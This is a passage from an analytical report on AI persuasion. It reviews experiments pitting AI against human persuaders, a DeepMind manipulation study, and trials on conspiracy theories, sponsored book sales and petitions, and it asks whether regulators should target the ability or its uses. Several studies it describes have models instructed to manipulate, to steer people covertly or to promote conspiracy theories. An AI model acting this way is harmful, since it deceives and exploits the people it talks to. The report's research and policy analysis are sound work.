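| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
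| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions that everyone argued for. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The tool improved their results by 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

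(The first four leads compare the humans with the AI's average over three studies. The last uses only the AI's results in the study with the coached debaters. On that basis the gap before coaching was 6.0 points, so it narrowed by about a third.)

The researchers found no individual who was as good as the AI, which averages alone could not show. The best human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's.

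Humans matched the AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of its messages. Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Restricting the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed reduced its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

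Throttling also reduced the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims reduced this to 75 per cent, which suggests that inaccurate claims contributed to the effect. How strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

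The R² of 0.89 describes group averages, so it doesn't show that counting claims would predict whether a particular person changes their mind. Throttling also changed message length, reply speed and the number of claims all at once, so the experiment can't show which of the three mattered. When the researchers put the number of words and the number of claims into the same statistical model, the number of claims had the stronger association with persuasion.

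Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies that they ended up making between 4 and 5. The throttled AI made 12 and only tied with them. Debaters may therefore persuade more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones, while the AI compensates by making more of them.

It also isn't clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a given person finds convincing. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. This last explanation comes close to manipulation as defined earlier, because the influence would come from a weakness in people's reasoning even if every claim were true.

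The rules of the contest probably favoured the AI somewhat. The researchers blocked pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and the humans could not type while waiting for a reply. A professional canvasser with a file of prepared answers might have done better, as might a friend of the person being persuaded.

### By-product or separate skill?

Evidence beyond the trend with computing power also suggests that persuasion is a by-product of general ability. The models that beat world-champion debaters were commercial products available to anyone, and the researchers added only an instruction. That instruction drew on fairly ordinary skills. A model also recalls relevant facts and arranges them into a readable answer when it helps with homework or compares two fridges.

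Some of the AI's lead may come from how quickly and how much it writes rather than how well it argues. Even a mediocre language model writes faster than a person. When researchers limited the length and speed of the AI's writing, it argued about as well as a coached debater. It became much more persuasive when they removed those limits.

Defenders of the separate-skill view can point out that the reward model made a model more persuasive without changing its general ability. They can add that outsiders can't see how companies post-train their models. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, and people may give higher ratings to answers they find convincing. If so, companies have been training their models to persuade for years without calling it that, and the "untrained" models in these experiments had already been trained to persuade. The best reply is that the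 ten open models, whose training was uniform and public, still became more persuasive with size.

The results so far suggest that most of the persuasive effect comes from general ability and that persuasion training adds a smaller, separable amount. With the reward model, the open models had an average effect of about 9.6 points, about a quarter of which came from the training. For commercial models, the training's share was about 6 per cent.

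These shares could grow. Hackenburg and colleagues think their method understates what a reward model can do, because their reward model chose only among replies written under the same instruction. A company with records of millions of sales conversations and the purchases that followed would have far more data to learn from. The shares could also shrink if general ability keeps improving quickly. The Levers study ended in May 2025 and the contest with human experts ended a year later, so neither covers later models.

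Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether instructions and reward models create an ability or reveal one. The answer may not matter much to a developer deciding whether to release a model. If the right paragraph of instructions makes the model 2 points more persuasive, anyone who knows the paragraph can get that increase either way.

### Could a developer remove it?

If persuasion were a self-contained skill, a developer could remove it and leave the rest of the model intact. Charities could no longer use the model to raise money, nor could lenders use it to sell loans, but people could still use it to learn about mortgages or vaccines.

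None of the experiments above tried to do this. The closest is the throttled AI, which researchers made less persuasive by restricting its messages. The restriction damaged its explanations but still left it persuasive. It kept about 70 per cent of its persuasive effect, while participants' ratings of how much they had learned from it fell by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues found that ratings of its arguments fell by the same amount, but ratings of how well it understood people and how enjoyable it was fell by only about half as much.

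The ability to explain a view and the ability to argue for it might go together. If someone asks a model why many economists like congestion charges, a good answer will mention traffic, pollution and the cost of delays, which also makes it a fairly good argument for a congestion charge. A developer could train the model always to present the other side as well, which would probably make its answers less persuasive. But a deployer could still ask for each side's best points and show people only one set.

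Research on "unlearning", which means making a trained model lose particular information or abilities, gives some further reason for caution. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested several methods on models that handle both images and text, and found that the methods weakened reasoning without targeting it. The paper also proposes a partial remedy, which steers the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves out the part of the adjustment that would interfere with reasoning. Something similar might work for persuasion, but that research aimed to erase sensitive information, which probably overlaps with reasoning much less than persuasion overlaps with explanation.

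*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) examined what makes a model try to persuade people when nobody has asked it to. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity towards persuasion, or towards traits such as flattery, had little effect. Training it on harmless examples of persuasion made it attempt persuasion more often on most kinds of topic, including harmful ones. If a single internal feature controlled persuasion, steering would probably have had more effect. This is only weak evidence about whether persuasive ability can be removed, because the experiment tested ways to increase the model's propensity to persuade and did not measure its effect on people.

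Developers are more likely to succeed with narrower targets. They could avoid training models to persuade, though anyone with enough data could later add that training to an open model. They could reduce false claims, which imitation training did in the Levers study without making the models less persuasive. They could also train a model to refuse requests to change people's minds, though a deployer who got around the refusals could still use its full persuasive ability.

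To test directly whether persuasive ability can be removed separately, researchers could retrain a model until its measured persuasive effect on participants fell, say from 12 points to 4. They would then ask a second group of participants to study an unfamiliar subject with the retrained model and take a quiz. If this group scored as well as people who had used the original model, persuasion would be separable from explanation. If it scored worse, developers would have to choose between reducing the model's persuasiveness and preserving its ability to teach.

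## Whether the ability carries over between subjects, audiences and actions

Most of the experiments described so far asked British people for their opinions on political questions. The lender's chatbot would talk to different people about a different subject, and would have to get them to sign loan agreements.

Researchers can test the breadth of a model's persuasive ability by trying it on several subjects, for example to see whether a model that changes minds about politics also has any effect on borrowers. If a common factor underlies performance on both tasks, the model that changes the most minds would also sell the most loans. To test for such a factor, researchers need to try several models or methods, each on more than one task, and few experiments have had that design.

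### Policy, finance and health

Google DeepMind's March 2026 manipulation study covered an unusually wide range of subjects and countries. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro as the persuader in all of them.

In the public policy experiments, participants considered a national policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger but with more risk of side effects. About a third of the participants read six cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which argued for one side. In half of these conversations the model had instructions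 to use manipulative cues, and in the other half it had instructions not to deceive.

The researchers recorded four outcomes:

- **Strengthened belief.** People who already leaned the persuader's way, or were neutral, moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.
- **Flipped belief.** People who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.
- **Free action.** People agreed to sign a petition, or asked to consult a financial or health adviser.
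- **Action with money.** People gave up part of a small bonus for a donation or a trial of the supplement, or staked it on their investment strategy.

The table compares the cards with the model under the manipulative instruction. Each figure is the percentage of people who showed the outcome, calculated from the study's counts.

| Outcome | Policy: cards | Policy: model | Finance: cards | Finance: model | Health: cards | Health: model |
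|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 47 | 56 | 17 | 49 | 58 | 59 |
| Flipped belief | 31 | 49 | 35 | 65 | 46 | 55 |
| Free action | 34 | 40 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Action with money | 12 | 15 | 52 | 62 | 10 | 11 |

The model did better than the cards in all twelve comparisons. Seven of the differences are statistically significant, three of them for policy, three for finance and one for health. These differences measure only the model's effect beyond that of the cards, so its full effect was probably larger.

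Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and that its effectiveness in any one of the three domains does not strongly predict its effectiveness in the others. But the ranking depends heavily on the cards used for comparison. The health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, strengthened the beliefs of 58 per cent of readers, while the finance cards did so for only 17 per cent. Among people who talked to the model, health ranks first for strengthened beliefs and second for flipped ones.

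The model also seems to have been worse at discussing health. When it was told to manipulate, participants rated its knowledge at 3.3 out of 5 on health, compared with 4.2 on finance and 4.4 on policy. When told not to deceive, it strengthened the health beliefs of 50 per cent of people, compared with 58 per cent for the cards. The researchers suspect that the model's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which would make the conversation dull.

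The finding that one domain doesn't predict another is about the size of a single model's effects. Those effects can differ between subjects even when there is a perfect common factor, as in case A earlier, so the finding isn't evidence against one. To find out whether the best persuader on policy is also the best on finance, the researchers would have had to test other models.

The study did vary the instruction, which gives a little evidence about methods. The manipulative instruction did at least as well as the other in all twelve comparisons, although only three of the differences were statistically significant. We would expect this if a method that works on one subject also tends to work on others. But the comparisons aren't independent, because the same people contributed to several of them.

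### Audiences in different countries

Akbulut and colleagues also found large differences between countries. Twenty-two of the 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US were statistically significant, compared with 5 of the 12 between the UK and the US.

These tests pool everyone who took part, including those who only read cards, so they don't show that the model was more persuasive in one country than another. Suppose 60 per cent of Indian participants signed a petition after talking to the model and 50 per cent after reading the cards, while the British figures were 40 and 30. Indians would be far more likely to sign, but the model's effect would be 10 points in both countries. The study does show that Indian participants behaved differently. For example, they were more willing to commit themselves on policy and health, even though their beliefs strengthened less often.

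Evidence about audiences is thinner than evidence about subjects. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups they examined, so the lead doesn't seem to depend on one susceptible type of person. But those participants, like the ones in India, had all volunteered for paid online studies. Someone who has never used a chatbot, or who is frightened about paying the rent, may respond quite differently.

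### Whether manipulative models persuade more

If persuasion succeeded mainly through manipulative techniques, researchers could use a model's propensity to manipulate as a measure of its capability to persuade. They could count guilt trips in transcripts without recruiting anyone to be persuaded. The DeepMind study is a useful test of this because its two instructions produced very different amounts of manipulation. In the policy experiments, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue under the first instruction and 8.8 per cent under the second.

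The manipulative instruction produced more than three times as much manipulation as the other, but this made little or no difference to persuasion. Under it, 56 per cent of people strengthened their belief, compared with 55 per cent under the other. The figures were 49 and 46 per cent for flipped beliefs, 40 and 39 for petitions, and 15 in both cases for donations. None of these differences is statistically significant.

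Among the individual cues, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging an outside group, or raising doubts about people and institutions around the participant, was associated with more change in belief. The model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting. If so, the resistance would explain both the appeal and its failure, so the correlation doesn't show that guilt backfires. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't adjust these correlations for the number of cues and outcomes they examined, so some may have arisen by chance.

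The cue counts are uncertain. The language model that identified the cues agreed with experts on about 95 per cent of clear cases, but with ordinary raters on only 57 per cent of deliberately difficult ones. The researchers counted cues only in the policy experiments. In finance and health, the manipulative instruction produced significantly better results on some measures, but nobody knows whether the cues were responsible. The other instruction also forbade the model to invent facts, which could explain part of the difference.

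### What the meta-analysis can show

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, examines whether the ability carries over between subjects by pooling 7 studies that compare AI with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants in total and yield 12 estimates of the difference between the two.

On average there was almost no difference, with AI ahead by 0.02 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.09). But the results varied a lot, and about 76 per cent of the variation was not due to chance. This raises the question of whether AI does relatively better on some subjects than on others.

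When the analysis considered subject alone, politics and health barely differed (a gap of 0.04 standard deviations, p = 0.64). In a combined analysis that also accounted for model type and for whether people had a conversation or read a single message, AI did better on health than on politics by 0.22 standard deviations, a statistically significant difference. People who cite the paper for stronger effects on health are relying on the combined analysis.

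The combined analysis deserves little weight. It estimates six quantities from 12 data points and, according to the paper, may overfit, meaning it may fit accidents in the data. It also implies that the old GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

A more basic problem is that all four health estimates come from two papers in which people read a single message, whereas four of the six politics estimates come from conversations. To compare the subjects fairly, the analysis has to estimate how much conversation adds without any data on conversations about health. The only like-for-like comparison is between GPT-3 models writing single messages on each subject, which leaves one health paper and one politics paper, with two estimates each. In the health paper, participants rated how effective the messages seemed, while the politics paper measured support for policies.

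Seven studies are enough to estimate a rough overall average for the models of the time, but far too few to separate the effects of subject, model and format, because most combinations of the three were never tested. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the analysis also provides little evidence about the models in the contest with human experts.

The meta-analysis and the DeepMind study compare AI with different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, even though health comes out best in the first and worst in the second. The meta-analysis compares AI with human persuaders, while the DeepMind study compares it with cards that happened to be unusually good on health. We can't tell from either on which subject a conversation with AI changes people's minds the most.

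### Elections, conspiracy theories and books

Trials on single subjects add to the evidence that the ability is broad. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on elections in the US, Canada and Poland and found that AI could shift voters' preferences. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it did so mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence. However, people may not vote according to the preference they report after a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the choice of candidate among the high-stakes outcomes that need further research.

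Conspiracy theories are a harder test because people who believe them are reputed to be immune to argument. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. A model then argued either for or against it. The first of four experiments had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. Average belief began at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against.

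Both effects appeared across different kinds of conspiracy theory, though their size varied. Belief in theories that the conversation never mentioned also shifted in the same direction. The figures are changes from before to after the conversation. Costello and colleagues did not use a control group because people in earlier studies had hardly changed their beliefs after talking to an AI about something unrelated.

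The average change was similar whether the model argued for or against a theory, but the spread of individual changes differed. When it argued against a theory, 16 per cent of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour, where small changes were more common. Everyone in the trial began unsure, so the results don't show how firm believers or firm sceptics would respond.

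Shopping is the subject closest to the lender's business. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers and let each choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book in three of the conditions.

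| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |

Persuasion therefore added 34.4 points to what the chatbot achieved by listing the books first. This is larger than most effects on political opinions, but people cared much less about which book they chose. After choosing, they could keep the book or swap it for a dollar, and about two-thirds took the dollar. In a pilot that offered two dollars, nearly everyone took the money. Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference between conditions in how often people kept their book. They take this as a sign of real conviction, since people who had followed the chatbot's advice valued their choices about as much as anyone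 else did. But the chatbot was steering people between books that most of them would give up for a dollar, so the trial can't show whether it could sell them something expensive.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested 233 people on hypothetical financial and emotional decisions. In both areas, manipulative chatbots moved people towards harmful options more than a neutral chatbot did. This is one of the few trials to include emotional problems such as low self-esteem and peer pressure, where facts are presumably less useful to a persuader.

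### From opinions to actions

Opinions are convenient to measure, but most people who pay for persuasion want to change what others do. Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults to test whether models could get people to sign real petitions, for causes ranging from protecting trees to changing the voting system.

The first experiment, in September 2025, used five models. In each conversation, the model was told to give information about the issue, to give information about the organisation behind the petition, or to follow an instruction drawn at random from a pool of 200 persuasive ones. Talking to a persuasive model increased petition signing by 12.8 points. People also gave the organisation about 5 per cent more of their bonus and were 11.3 points more likely to leave money with the organisation when they could redirect it to another charity.

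The second experiment, in March 2026, compared eight strategies from research on getting people to act. They included stirring up emotion, helping people plan when and how they would act, leading them through a series of small commitments, and asking them to imagine regretting inaction. A combined strategy let the model use any of the others. Signing rose by 19.7 points on average, and every strategy had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that persuasion extends to actions, at least those that take little effort.

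Surprisingly, the conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 conditions (each of the five models with each of the three instructions). In the second experiment, it was 0.18 across the eight strategies.

Compared with other instructions, the issue-information instruction did well at changing attitudes but not at getting people to sign the petition. It had done best on political opinions in the Levers study, and in the first experiment it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random instructions. But it produced about as many signatures as they did. In the second experiment it was again among the best for attitudes but the worst of all eight for signing, at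 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the combined strategy.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing people's minds and getting them to act are different tasks that succeed with different people. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and the effects on signing among those who did. Someone who has wanted a different voting system for years has little to learn from more facts about it, but may well sign if a chatbot suggests doing it now.

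The conspiracy trial has a similar gap between beliefs and actions. Arguing for a theory changed beliefs about as much as arguing against it. But Costello and colleagues found that arguing against the theory had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while arguing for it had little effect. Perhaps people who had become more inclined to believe a conspiracy theory were still reluctant to promote it in public.

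### Is there really no link?

A correlation of 0.05 sounds like firm evidence against a common factor, but 15 conditions are a small sample and eight are a very small one. To get a rough 95 per cent interval, we can convert each correlation r to a scale on which its error is close to normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3).

For the first experiment, z is 0.05 and the standard error is 1/√12, or 0.29. The interval for z runs from −0.52 to 0.62, which converts to correlations from −0.47 to 0.55. For the second experiment, the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45, and the interval for the correlation runs from −0.60 to 0.79. Even these intervals are a little too narrow, because the formula treats the conditions as unrelated, and the conditions in the first experiment were the same five models with three instructions each.

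The second experiment is therefore compatible with almost any correlation, including one above 0.7, the usual threshold for two measures of the same thing. The first rules out an observed correlation that high, but the underlying correlation may be higher because noise pulls the observed one towards zero.

In the second experiment, the ranking of strategies by their effect on signing is less reliable than the ranking by their effect on support for the petition. With about 1,000 people per strategy, each signing rate has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points, and the effects of all eight strategies lie within 7.5 points of one another. Two strategies that are 2 points apart could easily come out in the wrong order. Effects on support were much more spread out, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

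The published figures are enough for a rough version of the correction for unreliability described earlier. In the second experiment, a chi-squared test of the differences in signing between the eight strategies gave 22.42. If the strategies were all equally good, chance alone would give about 7. So chance accounts for around 7/22.42, or 31 per cent, of the variation in signing effects, and their reliability is about 0.69. The first experiment had only about 430 people per condition, which makes the chance variation 2.3 times as large. If the real differences were as big as in the second experiment, reliability would be about 0.49. Effects on attitudes are probably more reliable, because they correlated at 0.87 and 0.85 with how much people said they had learned. The table uses an assumed reliability of 0.8 for attitudes in both experiments.

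| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 15 | 8 |
| Observed correlation | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Rough 95% interval | −0.47 to 0.55 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Correlation corrected for noise | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Upper end of the interval, corrected | 0.88 | 1 (the maximum) |

The correction hardly changes the best estimates, which remain low, but it raises the upper ends of both intervals well above 0.7. The two experiments provide little evidence of a strong link between changing attitudes and getting signatures, but they don't rule one out.

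The result for information is better evidence that the two can diverge, because it compares about 1,000 people with about 7,000 and doesn't depend on a correlation between a handful of data points. The other seven strategies increased signing by about 20 percentage points on average, 4 more than issue information. The margin of error on that difference is about 3.3 points, even on the least favourable assumption about how many people signed. Hackenburg and colleagues had also committed in advance to examining the role of information in the second experiment, so they did not just pick out the worst of eight strategies afterwards.

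One reason not to read too much into this result is that every persuasive model had the same goal, to get a signature, and any change in attitudes was a side effect. A regulator worried about both political persuasion and loan sales has to consider a model that tries to change opinions in one conversation and close a sale in another. Performance at those two tasks might be more closely related than two outcomes of the same conversation.

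The second is that the strategies differed little in their effect on signing. The worst still achieved about two-thirds of the effect of the best. Someone who knew only that these models change attitudes, and guessed that any sensible strategy would increase signing by 20 points, would have been wrong by at most 4. The lack of a correlation makes it hard to predict which strategy will work best, but it matters much less for predicting whether the model can get signatures at all.

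### Raising money

If information does little to change people's actions, AI might lose its advantage over human persuaders when the aim is to get someone to give money. The last study comparing AI with human experts tested this on donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus.

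The researchers told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because this approach had done well at getting people to act in the petition experiments. They did not use the instruction that had worked best on opinions.

People who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more of their £1 bonus than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The difference between the model and canvassers was 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Most of that difference came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the model, while those who gave donated about 13 pence more.

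The same firm's canvassers had also competed against AI on political opinions. AI had just under twice their effect on opinions and more than three times their effect on donations. So AI's advantage over the canvassers carried over from opinions to actions, and it widened.

The donation study doesn't contradict the low correlations in the petition experiments, because it compared one AI system with people, while the petition experiments compared AI systems with one another. AI could be more persuasive than people on every task, including raising donations, even if a system's success at changing opinions doesn't predict whether it will raise more than other AI systems.

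The donation study also suggests a narrower reading of the finding on information. The model raised money with facts about what a gift would do, so facts can make people act, but facts about the problem may be less useful than facts about the effect of helping. The study didn't test the model with the issue-information instruction, so we don't know how much the change of strategy mattered. Participants' ratings don't show how much it mattered either. They rated the model above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, including several it had no instruction to use, so they may just have been reporting that they found it convincing.

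The effect on donations was also temporary. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount donated. A small effect on opinions, 1.9 points, was still detectable after a median of ten months. The temporary effect on donations may not matter to a fundraiser or a lender, who needs only one decision. A donor can't take the money back after losing interest in the cause, and a borrower who has signed a loan agreement still has to repay the loan.

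### What one result predicts about another

There is now a strong case that AI persuasion is a broad ability, since models influence people on many subjects and affect several kinds of action. Even on health, where the results are weakest, the model in the DeepMind study changed people's preferences between supplements more than a set of persuasive cards did.

The largest gap in this evidence is that it covers only low-stakes actions. Participants signed petitions, chose cheap books and gave away parts of small bonuses. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to more demanding behaviour such as vaccination or dieting. People may think much harder about a loan, since a bad one could cost them thousands of pounds, but they may also be more desperate and so easier to persuade.

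We don't yet know whether a common factor underlies persuasion across subjects, audiences and actions, and the answer may differ between methods and models. For methods, the evidence points against a strong common factor, because an instruction that was among the best at changing attitudes was the worst at getting signatures. A deployer can respond by changing the instruction, so the same firm could use one instruction to win arguments and another to close sales without changing the model.

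There is hardly any evidence from human participants on whether a model that is persuasive in one setting is also persuasive in others. The book trial found no significant differences between five leading models, so it gives no ranking to compare with their performance elsewhere. The donation study used only Claude Opus 4.6, which was chosen because it had consistently done best in the researchers' earlier studies. It raised a lot of money, but another model might have raised more. Dementaviciute and colleagues found low correlations between automated tests of persuasion, which is a reason to doubt that there is a strong common factor, but those tests don't involve people.

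A lender who learns that a model shifts political opinions by 12 points can expect it to have some success persuading customers. But if a rival model shifts opinions by 9 points, the lender has little basis for predicting which model would sell more loans.

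## Whether the danger lies in the ability or in its use

AI persuasion works on many subjects, so a rule against it would affect a great many harmless products. People who would rather regulate uses can put their case in four premises:

1. The same persuasive ability serves good and bad ends.
2. The ability causes harm only in combination with an audience, that audience's attention and a harmful aim.
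3. The audience, the attention and the aim belong to the deployment and not to the model.
4. Regulators should judge risk by whatever separates the harmful cases from the harmless ones.

If all four premises are true, regulators should judge the risk of AI persuasion by how people use it.

### One ability for good and bad ends

Felix Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) gives examples of persuasion that range from helping people quit smoking to recruiting them for a cult or swindling them. But Simon also insists that persuasion is quite different from manipulation. If cults and swindlers depend on manipulation, then the ability that harms people is not the one that helps smokers, and the first premise is false.

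However, a deployer can do a lot of harm without manipulating anyone. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, the model was about as persuasive when told not to deceive as when told to manipulate. A lender could sell a desperate customer a ruinous loan by truthfully telling them how soon the money will arrive.

The premise is weaker for fraud, which involves false statements by definition. Training a model never to invent an interest rate would hinder a fraudster but not the charity.

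### Getting people to listen

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing an existing view is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning. That saving is modest for a technology that writes arguments almost for free, but the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI does little to reduce.

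After the US midterm elections of November 2026, Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI had changed minds outside the laboratory. He found very few:

- **Adverts.** Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90 per cent of the spending and lost heavily.
- **Polls.** In key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. If the Republican adverts had worked, Tadepalli would have expected a late swing the other way.
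- **Text messages.** A few campaigns used chatbots to canvass by text. One reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.
- **Covert operations.** OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models described five of them. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads among real audiences. Many operations have had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, because nobody else was replying.

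He also mentions that a group called the Midas Project uncovered hundreds of fake accounts arguing for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but this is a guess.

The adverts and polls are weak evidence for Tadepalli's conclusion that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. An advert can't reply to people, so it doesn't test what the trials tested. Parties also lose elections for many reasons, and a poll would already include anyone AI had persuaded before it was taken.

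The text-message figure is more informative, because it shows how little influence to expect even from a very persuasive chatbot. David Rand, a senior author of the election experiments, says in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention after talking to AI, and about one in 25 in the US. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and its chatbot does equally well with everyone who replies:

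1,000,000 × 0.017 = 17,000 replies

17,000 / 25 = 680 switches, or 17,000 / 10 = 1,700 switches.

That is between 0.07 and 0.17 per cent of the voters texted. It might decide a close local race, but no poll could detect it. We should therefore expect to see no swing, even if the trial results carried over perfectly to the people who reply. Tadepalli's evidence supports the premise that persuasion requires people's attention, but we can learn little from it about what happens once a chatbot has that attention.

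He also suspects that people who volunteer for studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 per cent of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. This only partly answers his concern, because people can oppose a policy without caring much about it.

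Hackenburg and colleagues think that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for influencing the public. The AI in their contest had less than twice the effect of an elite debater, but one message can easily reach a thousand times as many people as another.

Hackenburg and colleagues say that campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use conversational AI to hold text conversations with the public. Their sources include a case study published by the company Convos about a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and a September 2026 misuse report from the AI company Anthropic. A company's account of its own work would be poor evidence that the conversations changed votes, and people who run covert operations rarely publish their results.

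Attention may not lie outside the model, however. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) agrees that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals in the real world, but treats persuasion as a loose family of abilities that includes capturing attention and building relationships. On that definition, a model can be good or bad at getting people to listen. If a better model wrote opening messages that got replies from 10 per cent of voters instead of 1.7 per cent, it would have nearly six times the audience with no change in who used it or why. Tadepalli's examples suggest that current models are a long way from this.

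### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their three studies of opinions, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues again. They did so 5 to 10 months after their conversations, with a median of 10 months.

| Persuader | Effect immediately (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | 95% interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
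| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At the follow-up, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers hadn't planned the follow-up in advance, but it is hard to dispute that most of the change in opinion disappeared.

Much of the effect probably disappeared early. Rand says that about half of it remained after a month in Britain, and a third in the US. If the effect had kept halving every month, 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.01 after ten months. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, but it suggests that the effect dropped rapidly and then a small part of it lasted.

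Because its effect fades, a single conversation is a poor way to change public opinion permanently. The fading matters less when the persuader can choose the timing. A campaign that reaches people just before an election needs the effect to last only until they vote.

Any fading of the effect may also matter less when people keep coming back. Someone who talks to an assistant once a week will have more than 40 conversations with it in ten months, and any of them could renew the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

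### Assistants that already have an audience

A campaign that texts strangers struggles to get their attention, but the companies behind popular assistants already have plenty of attention from users, who start the conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics, and that these conversations can shift their political views.

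*Risks from AI persuasion*, a post written when GPT-3 was a leading model, anticipated this problem. It argues that persuasion is limited mainly by the time available for personal interaction, which is why friends and partners probably influence people much more than strangers do. An assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters could earn people's trust on questions they can't check, and they might then let it choose and summarise their news. The post compares the influence of a companion chatbot to that of a charismatic, opinionated partner.

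People may also be less guarded with a machine. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person. Those who believed it was a chatbot argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, so participants may have seen little point in arguing with it. However, few people feel strongly about when to exercise, and the model was instructed to change participants' minds, which an ordinary assistant is not.

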